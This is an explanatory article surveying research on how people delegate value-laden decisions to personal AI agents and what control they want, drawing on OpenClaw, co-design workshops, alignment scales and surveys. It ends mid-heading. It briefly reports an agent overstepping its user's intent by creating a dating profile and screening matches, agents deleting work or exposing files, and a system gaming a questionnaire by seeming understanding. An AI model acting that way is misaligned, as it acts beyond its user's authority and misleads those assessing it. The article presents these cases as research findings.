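# How People Delegate Value-Laden Decisions to Personal AI Agents, and What Control They Ask For

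## What is a value-laden decision, and what does delegating one to an AI agent involve?

A personal AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for one person, often through that person's accounts and files. It can sort mail, move appointments, send messages and, in some products, pay for things. Most of this work is clerical, but some of it involves value-laden decisions, which depend on what the person cares about and which more facts will not settle. Delegating such a decision means giving the agent some or all of the authority to make it or carry it out.

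Suppose Maya missed her friend Lena's birthday dinner, and Lena has written to say that it hurt. Maya is busy at work, so she types to her agent, "Answer Lena for me." The agent can check the calendar and find that the dinner was on Thursday and that a meeting ran until nine. But it also has to decide whether to mention the meeting, which might sound like an excuse, whether to offer Lena Sunday, Maya's only free day, and whether to admit that Maya forgot, if she did. The agent can't settle these questions from the calendar, and someone else with the same calendar might answer all of them differently.

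### Risk, expertise and subjectivity

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reviews over 100 papers on how people make decisions with help from AI, and identifies four ways the tasks differ. Risk is what the decision puts at stake. Required expertise is how much training the task takes, from none for an invented puzzle to years for reading a cancer scan. Subjectivity is how far the answer depends on who is judging. Records eventually show whether a borrower repaid a loan, but the listener decides whether a song recommendation was good. The fourth dimension separates tasks where AI copies human judgement from tasks where it finds patterns that people miss. It applies only to objective tasks, so it doesn't cover one like writing an apology.

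Lai and colleagues drew up this list to judge whether one experiment's result carries over to another, and they don't claim that it is complete. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) borrowed three of the dimensions to describe the decisions facing an agent that speaks for a patient at the end of life. They count a decision as high-risk when it involves large financial or emotional losses that are hard to reverse, and as high-subjectivity when it needs interpretation in context and may have several equally valid outcomes.

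Subjectivity is what makes a decision value-laden. The table places a few decisions roughly, and a reader could argue with some of the cells.

| Decision | Risk | Expertise needed | Subjectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will this borrower repay? | High | High | Low |
| Which song next? | Low | None | High |
| How to answer Lena | A friendship | No training, but knowledge of Lena | High |
| Which of two charities gets $200 | Low for the giver | Some, about what each achieves | High |
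| Whether to refuse resuscitation | Life or death | Medical facts from doctors, the rest from the patient | High |

The expertise column is hard to apply to personal decisions. In the experiments that Lai and colleagues reviewed, risky tasks usually called for professional training as well. A personal decision can be risky without requiring such training. Maya knows more than anyone about how to answer Lena, though no course teaches it.

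Most of the tasks in the review were objective, and Sim and colleagues point out that earlier work on delegation mainly covered less risky or less subjective decisions, such as consumer choices and hiring. People's willingness to let AI predict loan defaults may therefore be weak evidence of whether they would let it apologise on their behalf.

### Why accuracy is hard to define

We can measure the accuracy of loan predictions by checking them against who repaid. Lai and colleagues hold that accuracy scores like this suit only tasks with a ground truth, meaning a correct answer that doesn't depend on whom you ask. A subjective question can be replaced with an objective one, but that changes what is being asked. For example, "Which film will earn the most?" has a correct answer, but that answer is of little use to someone choosing a film to watch tonight.

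Suppose that Maya's colleague Tom missed the same dinner. Maya thinks friends owe each other the plain truth, so she would write that she forgot. Tom thinks it is kinder not to tell Lena he forgot, so he would write only that he is sorry and wants to make it up to her. Neither view is mistaken. If an agent sent the same reply for both of them, it would go against the values of at least one, and a score based on what most raters prefer would not reveal the conflict.

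The natural fix is to ask Maya what she would have sent and check whether the agent's reply matches. Sim and colleagues report a figure of this kind for their agent. Agreement with the user is a better measure than majority taste, but it also has problems. Maya may not know what she wants to say until she reads a draft, and she may change her mind by evening. And if nearly everyone would apologise to Lena, an agent that knows nothing about Maya will match her on that point too, so agreement is more informative in cases where people differ.

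Ordinary accuracy still applies to parts of the errand. A reply that gets the day of the dinner wrong is wrong for everybody.

### From software agents to OpenClaw

People proposed handing goals to software long before it could write well, and the early argument was about scale. Clicking through menus works for printing a file but not for searching hundreds of networks, so the computer scientist Alan Kay called for background processes that would copy their users' goals and carry them out. In 1997, Allen Milewski and Steven Lewis examined the handover itself in *Delegating to Software Agents*. An early essay, *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, argued that relatively little work dealt with how people might experience agents or how to design agents that people feel comfortable with.

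*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces delegation through older research, which defined it as relying on another's action to reach a goal and graded it by how much of the task the delegate decides. The definition still works, but a single instruction can now lead an agent to edit files, spend money and message outsiders before the user sees anything.

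Ma and colleagues study OpenClaw, free, open-source software that runs on the user's own computer. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under an earlier name. The user talks to it through a chat app such as WhatsApp, and a language model, usually hosted elsewhere by a company, does the reading and writing. By August 2026 the project had more than 370,000 stars, which work like public bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Larger companies followed with their own agents. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, looks back at OpenClaw's first year in *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, which lists Google's Gemini Spark, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. The dots work around the clock on OpenAI's servers.

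Such an agent works through its user's accounts. When it answers Lena, Lena gets a message from Maya.

### One delegation, step by step

Ma and colleagues define a "run" as one stretch of delegated work, from the user's instruction to the outcome the user reads afterwards. In Maya's errand, five steps fall inside the run and a sixth comes after it. She can intervene at every step, but more effectively at some than at others.

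1. Instruction. Maya says what she wants, and because she says so little she hands over a lot. This is the cheapest place to step in. She can set a limit ("don't blame the meeting") or hold back some authority ("show me first").

2. The agent's picture of its user. The agent fills the gaps from whatever it holds about Maya. In OpenClaw, part of this picture is a text file named USER.md. The blank version, OpenClaw's *USER template*, has lines for a name and a time zone and then prompts such as "What do they care about?" and "What annoys them?" OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes separate files for standing rules and for the agent's own tone. Maya can open these files and change them before she delegates anything.

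3. Choice. The agent settles on one reply out of many. Maya gets a say here only if someone has built in an approval request, a pause in which the agent asks its user before it takes a step.

4. Action. The message goes out. Maya can override the agent, which means stopping, replacing or reversing what it decided, but how much that achieves depends on the action. She can delete a calendar entry and nobody is the wiser. A message that Lena has read stays read.

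5. Report. The agent tells Maya what it did, in full or in summary. She can only object to what she can see, and "Replied to Lena" leaves out the sentence that would have made her wince.

6. Correction. Maya changes what the agent believes about her values, so that later decisions differ. She can tell it, or edit the file. According to OpenClaw's *User model*, an edit takes effect on later turns even in a session that is already running.

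Override and correction are easy to confuse. If Maya sends Lena a second, better message, that override fixes Thursday's problem, but unless she also corrects the agent, it may still write the same cold paragraph to the next friend.

The middle steps matter because an agent can act on a misread request. When a chatbot misreads a request, Ma and colleagues note, the user can ignore the poor answer, but an agent can open files its user never meant to expose or permanently delete work. An agent can also interpret a vague instruction more broadly than its user expects. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up his OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to join platforms built for agents. He later found that it had made him a profile on an experimental dating site and was screening matches. He said the profile did not reflect him authentically.

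A coping strategy is something a person does to handle the uncertainty, discomfort or risk of handing over a choice. For example, Maya might check her sent folder every ten minutes, or let the agent write to her dentist but never to her friends. She experiences delegation regret if she ends up wishing she had never let the agent write to Lena.

### Consult, draft, act

An agent can take one of three roles in the errand. It consults when it only advises, for instance by telling Maya that mentioning the meeting may sound defensive. It drafts when it writes the reply for her to review. It acts when it sends the reply without further review.

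These roles roughly match levels on the ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, which Shneiderman (2020) reprints in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. At levels two to four, the computer offers options or suggests one, which is consulting. At level five, it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, as when an agent drafts a message and sends it once the user agrees. From level seven upwards, it acts first, and the levels differ in whether the human is told. Level six falls between drafting and acting. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts, so it would go ahead if Maya were in a meeting and missed the request.

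A single agent can play different roles at different steps. Anthropic's Claude Duet, an agent for professionals and small businesses, checks mail and calendars unprompted but shows its user exactly what it plans to do before sending a message or making a payment, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*.

Two further terms, "proxy" and "advocate", describe whom the agent speaks for and with what authority. A proxy decides for someone who is absent or unable to decide. If Maya were under anaesthetic and her agent chose how to answer Lena, it would be her proxy. An advocate argues for its user's wishes but does not make the final decision. If Lena's friends were voting on a new date for the dinner, Maya's agent could argue for Saturday and leave the vote to them.

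### Control and autonomy on separate axes

The ten levels form a single scale, and each step up gives the machine more control and the person less. Shneiderman thinks this picture misled designers for decades. He replaces it with a chart that puts human control and computer automation on separate axes, each running from low to high, so that a design can increase one without reducing the other.

Shneiderman's most relevant example is a device that gives hospital patients pain relief, because only the patient can tell how much it hurts. A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed amount, so automation and control are both low. A more automated machine could vary the dose by time of day and sensor readings, but it would give the patient no more control, and the sensors still can't measure felt pain. A hand trigger gives the patient control with little automation, apart from a lock that blocks further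 doses for six to ten minutes. The fourth design combines high control with high automation. The patient squeezes the trigger to ask for more, and software calculates a suitable dose for that patient and disease while preventing an overdose. Shneiderman presents this last design as a goal and offers no trial of it, but phone cameras already work similarly. They set focus and exposure automatically, while the user frames the picture, takes it, and can tap to move the focus.

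When other researchers apply the chart to AI, they tend to rename the second axis. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) labels it AI autonomy, as do Sim and colleagues. But if autonomy means acting without asking, more autonomy seems to mean less control by definition, which would turn the two axes back into a single ladder. Sim and colleagues use this single-ladder view themselves when they describe research on delegation as placing systems on "a continuum between human control and AI autonomy", although they plot their own results on two axes.

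The objection holds only if control means approving each step. Maya can also exercise control beforehand, by setting limits, and afterwards, through what she can inspect and reverse. Suppose she lets her agent write to friends by itself, but forbids it to make excuses or commit her to plans on Sundays. It must show her the full text of each message on her phone at once, then wait ten minutes before sending it. When the agent reads the thread, finds a free evening and replies to Lena without asking Maya, Maya still has considerable control over the reply. Lena can't unread a message, so Maya has to exercise most of that control before the ten minutes are up.

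Both automation and human control can also be excessive. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) lists over-automation and over-control as separate kinds of failure. Shneiderman's example of over-automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers left an automatic flight-control system out of the manual and did not train pilots to switch it off. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple lock would prevent. A personal agent's maker can add locks too. For example, Claude Duet will not trade stocks even if its user approves.

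Shneiderman offers no way to measure either axis and lists such measures as future work. For now, judging whether Maya has enough control depends partly on asking her. She might tell an interviewer that she wants to read every message to a friend before it goes out (her stated preference), then approve six in a row without opening them on a busy Tuesday (her revealed preference). Some researchers go beyond interviews and have people like her help shape the agent, a method called co-design.

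## How do researchers find out what people want from an agent that represents them?

Researchers can ask people what they want from an agent, but people often can't state their values in advance, and they find it hard to imagine a system they have never used.

The first difficulty is that some values are tacit, meaning that people act on them without having put them into words. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) give an example in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*. An assistant answers email for a teacher who values consistency and has turned down requests for thesis extensions before. When a student asks for one after a family emergency, the assistant politely refuses. The teacher would have said yes, because in a case this serious, care for the student outweighs the rule. An interviewer who had asked the teacher about extensions a week earlier might have heard only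 about consistency.

In *Reflections on using the story completion method in designing tangible user interfaces*, Gooch, Bandara and colleagues (2024) describe how they ran into the second difficulty when they asked people online to write stories about devices for recording moods. They wanted ideas for tangible devices, which people turn, press or wear instead of tapping a screen. Although they first showed everyone five videos of such devices, about half of the stories had no tangible device in them.

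Researchers try to give people something specific to react to, such as the start of a story, a box of Lego or an agent that already works.

### Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design is a general framework for building technology around what people care about. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2006) divide the work into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, and expect designers to move back and forth between them. One of their case studies is about informed consent to cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser.

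Public Sphere Project's *value sensitive design*, a short guide to the framework, describes three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, researchers ask whom a design affects and how to trade off competing values. In the empirical one, they study how the affected people understand and experience the technology. In the technical one, they examine which values an existing mechanism supports, or start from a value and look for a mechanism that would support it.

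Suppose a team applied this to Maya's agent and its message to Lena. In the conceptual investigation, they would list Maya and also Lena, whom designers would call an indirect stakeholder because she receives the agent's messages without having chosen to use it. The team might notice that Maya wants to save time while Lena wants an apology from Maya herself. They would then interview both women and might learn that Lena minds only when she isn't told that the agent wrote a message. The technical question would be whether the agent can label the messages it writes. If Maya hated the label, the team would return to the conceptual question of whose wish should prevail.

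Including Lena matters in practice. *Futuring Social Assemblages* (2026) reports a design study in which 24 people explored AI that takes part in their social lives. The AI often worsened the problems between people that it was meant to ease, and it harmed the privacy of others drawn into the exchange. It could also threaten the user's sense of agency and identity. A team that asked Maya only whether the agent was convenient could miss these harms.

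### Stories, models and prototypes

Value sensitive design doesn't specify how to get people talking. One method is story completion, in which a researcher writes the opening of a story, called the stem, and each participant writes the rest. Psychologists have long used it for subjects that people find awkward to discuss. Gooch and colleagues give the example of a study of virtual reality pornography, in which the stem ends with a man called Jack adjusting his new headset. The stem didn't mention loneliness, but one participant wrote that Jack saw "a dark path to social exclusion" and took the headset off.

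A good stem leaves a lot open. Gooch and colleagues chose names that don't suggest a class or race, and set their stories in 2030 and 2050 so that writers wouldn't stick to today's devices. Cambre, Reig and colleagues (2020) did something similar with voice assistants in *All Rise for the AI Director*, asking each of 149 people to complete a story set in 2050 at home, at the doctor's, at school, at work or on public transport.

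Researchers read the finished stories to find shared worries and features worth building. Gooch and colleagues had worked on privacy for years, yet they found a case in the stories that they hadn't considered, in which several people share one privacy device and it has to decide what to do about a breach. The method is also fairly quick. Analysing 50 stories took them about as long as analysing ten hour-long interviews, and they had no interviews to conduct.

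In many design fictions, researchers write the whole story and participants respond to it. For *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures* (2025), ten designers worked through story cards about Idy, an imaginary agent that helps a design team look for inspiration, and then filled in a worksheet. Participants can also write the fiction themselves. *Design Considerations for Data Daemons* (2021) describes a workshop about "daemons", imaginary agents that manage a person's data. The daemons gave participants a common language. The group then wrote stories about them, drew design considerations from the stories, and used these to rewrite the stories over several rounds.

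Other researchers ask people to build a model of their agent from craft materials and explain it. The model doesn't have to work, but the people building it have to decide who uses the agent, where it is located and what it can access.

Prototypes bring people closer to real use. In a Wizard of Oz test, a researcher secretly plays the agent while the participant gives it tasks. Prototypes that people can train come even closer to real use. The participant corrects a working agent's answers and sees whether the next ones improve, as in Sim and colleagues' study of end-of-life decisions.

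| Method | What participants do | What it is good for | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story completion | Finish a story | Collecting hopes and fears from many people | Online, researchers can't ask what a writer meant |
| Design fiction written by researchers | React to an imaginary agent | Comparing reactions to one idea | Researchers have already designed the agent |
| Model-building | Make an agent and explain it | Finding wishes that no product meets | Nobody learns whether the agent would work |
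| Wizard of Oz | Give tasks to a hidden person | Seeing reactions to particular mistakes | The person may be more capable than real software |
| Trainable prototype | Correct a working agent | Bringing out values through disagreement | It covers only the decisions the prototype can handle |

A prototype that people can train seems the best way to uncover tacit values. The teacher in Hegemann and colleagues' example would discover the exception when reading the refusal. But people can only correct an agent that has already been built, so stories and models remain useful for deciding what to build.

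### AI Otherwise

Researchers at the University of Southampton combined stories with models to find out what everyday users want from a trusted personal agent. Their first two workshops led to *AI Otherwise*, an illustrated workbook from the parent project, Citizen-Centric AI Systems (CCAIS). Eight people took part in December 2024 and six others in January 2025. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) mentions legal experts, students, priests, journalists and retirees among the participants.

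The researchers first gave participants a short introduction to AI and agents. Participants then built their agents from materials like Lego, Play-Doh and magazine cut-outs, and described the people, activities, setting and technology around them. They also completed two stories set in 2035, one happy and one unhappy. The unhappy one opened with "I woke up this morning and something awful had happened with my AI agent."

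Schneiders and colleagues count 14 objects, though the workbook's catalogue has 15 entries. Many were for chores or company. One participant made a cat-like companion that cheers its owner up and looks after the real cats. Another imagined two disabled friends who live far apart going on a virtual skiing holiday in Switzerland.

A few of the agents would have to make value-laden decisions. "Real Life Santa" would take a budget and some information about a person, draw up a list of gifts and deliver them. A faith-based assistant would help a congregation check what it is taught against religious writings. A personal assistant would plan its owner's diet, shopping, cooking and forest walks, and act as a "relationship manager". Its maker's unhappy story was that a glitch might make it cook the trash instead of taking it out.

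In *AI Otherwise Workshop*, Zhang (2024) says the team used reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers sort what people said into themes while examining their own influence on the sorting. The workbook quotes the participants but doesn't list themes, values or requirements, so readers have to infer them. Emotional support and relief from housework each come up several times. On privacy, one participant thought the most important question for users was "How will the company treat our data?", and another wanted a robot that could adapt to new places without collecting a lot of data.

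The participants disagreed about whether an agent should resemble a person. Someone designing a companion for lonely people was drawn to humanoid robots with facial features. The maker of the skiing agent insisted that it look nothing like a human. A third person wanted to be able to tell humans from humanoids in 2035. A designer could let each user choose their agent's appearance, but that wouldn't help the third person, who has to deal with other people's agents.

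### From a carer's robot to a requirement

One participant's robot shows how much work it takes to turn a wish into a requirement. The participant got the idea from their grandparents, one of whom had become the other's full-time carer, and built the robot to do the carer's work. It cleans, locks the front door, makes phone calls and tells "whoever else you're living with that everything is OK at home".

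The workbook leaves the next steps to designers. They could first name the value behind the wish, which is probably reassurance, since the carer wants to go out without worrying. They could then turn that value into behaviour, for example "While the carer is out, the agent sends a message every two hours to say that all is well."

But the designers have to define "OK" for the agent. If the grandfather skips lunch, he may think everything is fine, but his wife may not. He may also resent having it reported. So the designers might revise the requirement to "The agent reports only what the person receiving care has agreed to share, except that it always reports a fall." They could test this by staging a skipped lunch and a fall and reading the agent's messages.

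The participant wanted updates, but the designers added the exception for falls, and another team could handle falls differently without contradicting anything the participant said. Gooch and colleagues consider a translation step normal in co-design, since someone with technical knowledge has to judge what is viable, but in this example the designers also made a moral choice.

### Three lessons from Southampton

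The Southampton team took the objects to a third workshop, with 43 people from government, industry, AI research and non-governmental organisations. The participants split into five groups, each with the workbook and two or three objects. They placed each object on a timeline from 2025 to 2035, at the point when they thought it could be built and deployed. They also discussed whether the objects would work, how to improve them, and what resources and infrastructure the objects would need.

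One of the three lessons Schneiders and colleagues draw is that it is difficult to turn participants' ideas into systems someone can build, and they present this workshop as their response. They suggest following it with feasibility studies, prototypes and further feedback for each object. Their three-page paper doesn't give the groups' verdicts, so it is unclear what happened to the carer's robot.

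Experts and members of the public may mean different things by "agent" or "artificial intelligence", so the team's introduction was meant to give everyone the same starting point. But an introduction can also steer people. The researchers, who come from a computer science department, ask whether they are objective and answer "No. Of course not." They try to stay aware of their biases and reduce the nudging.

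Schneiders and colleagues also found it hard to involve people meaningfully. Recruiting a varied group is difficult, and participants should see what comes of their work and get more from it than an Amazon voucher. Each workshop had new participants, which brought in more people but meant that those who made the objects missed the experts' discussion of them. They now think the same people should stay involved from the first idea to a possible product. Otherwise there is a risk of "participation washing", where an organisation uses the appearance of public involvement to make its decisions look better.

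### Requirements from a technology company

For *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) gathered requirements from people much closer to the technology. They advertised on message boards at a large technology company and invited 12 of the 77 people who expressed interest. Six had relevant professional expertise, mostly as engineers. Five others already used agents, and one was unfamiliar with them. The researchers interviewed the six experts about building agents or similar systems, then showed all 12 participants slides of existing agents and asked which features they would want in various situations.

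One participant in this study said that agents in messaging apps should have limited access to hidden chats. From this and other comments about what an agent may do or know, the researchers derived a requirement that design tools should help people limit an agent's tasks and its knowledge of the user. They derived five more requirements, built a tool called AgentUXlab to meet all six, and tested it with 14 people. A designer can use it, for instance, to make an agent ask for confirmation before a purchase.

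These are requirements for tools that designers use to prototype agents, so they don't settle how an agent should behave. Someone still has to decide, for example, whether an agent may read Maya's hidden chats. One participant, commenting on how often an agent should ask for input, said "everybody wants something different".

The starting categories also came largely from existing products. Liang and colleagues reviewed eleven agents, interviewed eight practitioners, and then ran a Wizard of Oz test with 20 users. The test produced no new categories, which they took as support for the list. But the users were booking holiday rentals and shopping online. If some had been using the agent to apologise to a friend, they might have raised concerns missing from the list, such as whether the friend should know who wrote the message.

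### A questionnaire for perceived value alignment

Hegemann and colleagues wanted a measure for comparing agents across many situations. They define perceived value alignment as how closely a person feels an agent's values, goals and preferences match their own after seeing how it behaves.

Hegemann and colleagues collected 1,429 statements from earlier questionnaires, removed duplicates and irrelevant items, and had seven experts rate the remaining 274, which narrowed the list to 106. They then showed each participant one of six scenarios, including a self-driving car, a photo editor and a medical robot that enforces health goals against its user's will. In all, 601 people in the US and UK completed the survey. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds statements people tend to answer alike, and kept 13 statements after a further check on a second sample.

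Eight of these measure value understanding, with statements such as "knows why I prefer a certain action". The other five measure value manifestation, which is whether the agent's behaviour reflects the person's values. All five are worded negatively, such as "led me away from what I wanted", so a rating of *x* on the five-point scale counts as 6 − *x*. If *U* is the average of the understanding items and *M* is the average of the reversed manifestation items, the overall score is (*U* + *M*) / 2.

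Two agents with different strengths can get the same overall score. Suppose an agent talks sensitively with Maya about Lena but then sends a message Maya hates. Maya might give it 4.5 for understanding and 2 for manifestation, which averages 3.25. A curt agent that sends exactly the right message might get 2 and 4.5, and so the same average. Hegemann and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both parts alongside the overall score.

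To check that the scale detects misalignment, the researchers showed people a travel agent planning a budget trip to London. One version planned for London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. Compared with the version that got the trip right, it scored almost one standard deviation lower on manifestation and almost half a standard deviation lower on understanding. This shows that the scale can detect failure. But nearly everyone would mark down a trip to the wrong city, so it is weaker evidence that the scale would detect the disagreement between Maya, who wants to admit she forgot, and Tom, who wants to leave that out. A risky left turn by a self-driving car, which is closer to a difference in values, lowered the manifestation score by 0.8 standard deviations but the understanding score by only 0.24.

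Researchers also can't use the questionnaire to discover a value they hadn't thought of. Respondents rated statements that the authors and other researchers had written, and they reacted to videos and chat transcripts rather than their own agents. Some statements may lower the scores of agents that people would be happy with. One is about whether the agent "understands things as a human would", and another is about whether the agent and the user have similar identities. Someone could disagree with both and still approve of everything the agent did. Hegemann and colleagues add that a system trained to raise its score might learn to seem understanding without becoming so.

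### What small workshops can establish

The Southampton workshops are easy to criticise as evidence of what people want, because 14 people who agreed to come to a workshop on AI don't represent the public, and neither do 12 volunteers at a technology company. But small groups are normal in this kind of research. Gooch and colleagues reviewed early design work on tangible devices from 2020 to 2023 and found that the median workshop had 12 participants and that most workshops took place in a single location.

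The materials probably shaped the results as well. Most of the Southampton agents have bodies. They include robots, pets, a flying parcel carrier and a fake burger that releases a scent while its owner eats. OpenClaw, which appeared less than a year later, is software without a body. The participants may have wanted robots, but people given Play-Doh are likely to make something with a shape. Gooch and colleagues saw a similar effect when they suggested particular objects in one of their stems. Writers built their stories around those objects and explored fewer other ideas.

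The participants in Southampton also hadn't lived with the agent they described. A person might love the idea of Real Life Santa but feel uneasy when a friend thanks them for a present they didn't choose. Other researchers get closer to real use by asking people to keep diaries of moments when an AI system misjudged their values.

The participants also had little say over what happened next. The project page for CCAIS's *AI Otherwise* lists a fourth workshop in May 2025 and describes the study as ongoing, but the only output it lists is the workbook. Even when public deliberations ask larger groups to agree on recommendations, companies don't have to build anything in response.

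Gooch and colleagues defend small workshops as a way to understand a few people deeply at an early stage, when designers are still trying to turn a vague idea into specific goals. They would add story completion to reach more people in less depth. At that early stage, even one participant can reveal a problem the designers might have missed, such as a worry that the agent will report a skipped lunch.

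The arithmetic partly supports this defence. If one person in ten has a certain worry, a random group of 14 has about a 77% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>14</sup>) of including someone who has it. For a worry that one person in fifty has, the chance is about 25%. Volunteers aren't a random group, and people don't always mention their worries, so the real chances could be quite different. A workshop of this size can still plausibly turn up many of the common concerns, but researchers need surveys and experiments with far more people to learn how common each one is and how people would choose when two of them conflict.

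## Which decisions do people hand over, and how much of each?

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues asked 289 American adults how much of various everyday tasks they would want an AI agent to do (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026).

Wheeler and colleagues wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life. Each of the 289 respondents rated one randomly chosen scenario from every area, for a total of 2,601 ratings. Respondents had to imagine that an AI system could do the whole task, then say how much of the task they would want it to do: none (0), a little (1), a moderate amount (2), a lot (3) or the entire amount (4).

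| Area | Average rating | Two of the five scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking flights and hotels; making a packing list |
| Communication | 2.37 | Drafting messages; scheduling appointments |
| Learning | 2.26 | Practising a language; making flashcards |
| Household | 2.09 | Finding recipes; checking for gas leaks |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Cancelling subscriptions; tracking a budget |
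| Workplace | 1.96 | Sorting receipts; reviewing job applicants |
| Physical health | 1.95 | Looking into symptoms; tracking medication |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Writing stories; editing videos |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Keeping a journal; finding ways to cope with stress |

People disagreed a lot about how much to hand over, which the averages don't show. In personal finance, 17% of ratings were for handing over the entire task and 19% were for handing over none of it. In mental health, 32% were for none of it, but 10% were for all of it.

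The areas also mix clerical work with value-laden decisions. Communication scored high, but its five scenarios include translation, meeting notes and dealing with customer service, and none is an apology. We can therefore infer little from its score of 2.37 about whether people would let an agent answer Lena. On average, fewer than 60 people rated each scenario, and Wheeler and colleagues report these ratings only by area.

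Everyone in the sample had used AI before, 62% had a positive attitude towards it, and more than half used a chatbot at least once a day. People with less experience might well want to hand over less. Respondents most wanted to hand over travel tasks, but the median respondent would pay only $5 to automate one, compared with $15 for a workplace task.

### What goes with wanting more automation

Wheeler and colleagues then used regression to estimate how the rating changes with each factor while the others stay fixed. Trust in the agent mattered most. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, went with 0.47 points more desired automation. Going from no trust to complete trust would therefore add about 1.9 points, roughly twice the gap between travel and mental health.

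The other links were weaker. People wanted more automation if they were willing to let the AI lead in a team (0.20 per point), had already used AI for the same task (0.16), or expected to save money (0.07 per point). They wanted less if they worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling (−0.08 per point).

The result for trust is partly circular. Someone who would let an agent book the whole holiday will naturally also say they trust it to do so, and the question about letting the AI lead overlaps even more with the rating it is supposed to explain. The respondents gave all these answers within minutes of each other, so we can't tell from them whether more trust would lead people to delegate more.

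### Why privacy seemed not to matter

With everything else in the regression held fixed, the rating had no detectable link with concern about privacy, how much a task affects one's own well-being or identity, or how much it affects people one cares about.

The estimate for privacy concern is almost exactly zero and fairly precise. Even at the edges of the 95% confidence interval, going from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned" would change the rating by less than 0.2 points. Privacy could still matter to delegation, though, because of the variables the regression holds fixed.

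Suppose Maya worries that her agent will pass on what Lena wrote. That worry makes her trust the agent less, so she doesn't let it reply. Her privacy worry led to the decision, but a regression that compares her only with people who trust the agent as much as she does will attribute the decision to trust. Respondents also worried most about privacy in mental health and personal finance, and wanted the least automation in mental health. The regression sets aside average differences between areas, so it can't show whether the greater worry about privacy in mental health led people to want less automation there.

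The null result means only that, among people who trust an agent equally with the same kind of task, those who worry more about privacy want about as much automation as the rest. This is compatible with Wheeler and colleagues' conclusion that privacy is one consideration among several and not a simple veto, although some individuals may still treat it as a veto.

The result for identity is also hard to interpret because the question combined identity with well-being. It asked how much the results of a task affect "your long-term well-being or identity", so someone could give a high answer while thinking about their blood pressure or their novel. High stakes can also push people in opposite directions. Tom might hand over his budget because a mistake would be serious, while Maya might write the apology herself because it is too personal to delegate. Wheeler and colleagues estimated a single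 average effect across all nine areas, so opposite effects could cancel out. This could also happen with the result for tasks that affect other people.

### Three advisors built from one person's values

An obvious way to earn trust would be to build an agent that shares its user's values, though such an agent may still reach different decisions from the user, and an agent that reaches the same decisions may care about different things.

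To separate these, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues built three AI advisors for each of 121 people in the US and UK (*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 2026). Participants first completed a questionnaire, rating how similar they were to the people in 21 short descriptions. Their ratings gave them a score for each of the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Two of these are benevolence, which means caring for the people close to you, and achievement, which means personal success.

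They then read eight dilemmas that each set two values against each other. In one, your best friend is anxious about the thirtieth birthday party she has planned for months, but you are burned out and behind on a big presentation for Monday, and you must decide whether to go or stay home and prepare. The researchers had a language model write four replies to each dilemma, one for each combination of decision and value. The participant's scores determined which advisor gave which reply.

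| Advice | Reason given | If you score higher on benevolence | If you score higher on achievement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go | She has always supported you, and being there shows that you care | Full match | Not shown |
| Go | Handling demanding commitments builds your reputation | Decision only | Reasons only |
| Stay home | You'd be too drained to be warm, and can give her real attention later | Reasons only | Decision only |
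| Stay home | The presentation tests your competence, so protect your results | Not shown | Full match |

For someone who scores higher on benevolence, Park and colleagues treat going to the party as the decision that fits her values. The full-match advisor tells her to go for her friend's sake. The decision-only advisor also tells her to go, but for the sake of her reputation. The reasons-only advisor tells her to stay home and argues that this is the caring thing to do.

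Each advisor had a colour and kept its role through all eight dilemmas so participants could get to know it. The other dilemmas included whether to take a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics, whether to let your boss pay for dinner, and whether to leave a corporate job for an art residency.

Park and colleagues inferred "your decision" from the questionnaire instead of asking participants what they would do. Someone who cares a great deal about her friends might still stay home that evening. The reasons-only advisor recommended the opposite of what a participant's scores favoured, but that wasn't necessarily the opposite of what she wanted.

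### Whom people would ask

After each dilemma, participants chose which advisor they would want to ask if they faced such a decision. They picked the reasons-only advisor 40% of the time, the full match 31% and the decision-only advisor 29%. The preference is modest, since random choice would give each about 33%, but it is unlikely to be chance.

It is also surprising, because people tend to favour AI responses that agree with them. Park and colleagues suggest that people ask for advice partly to hear an alternative, and that they welcome it more when it appeals to something they already care about.

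But it seems at least as plausible that participants preferred the reasons-only advisor because it helped them justify self-interested choices. Of the 121 participants, 107 scored higher on concern for others than on success and power. In half of the dilemmas, their reasons-only advisor recommended the self-interested option and gave an unselfish reason for it. For example, it told them to take the better-paid job because they could press for better conduct from inside the company. Park and colleagues did find that the preference for the reasons-only advisor was stronger in these dilemmas. To decide between the two explanations, they would need to know which option participants were leaning towards before reading any advice.

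Participants may also not have noticed the differences clearly. In 31 of 95 written explanations of which advisor they liked best, people mentioned that it matched their own views or choices. Nine of those 31 explanations were for the full match, 12 for the decision-only advisor and 10 for the reasons-only advisor. When the researchers tested the replies beforehand, readers could usually tell which value a single reply appealed to. But they rated pairs of replies that gave the same advice for different reasons at only 3.02 on a scale from 1 (the same reason) to 5 (clearly different reasons).

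### Who refuses to consult, and who refuses to let it act

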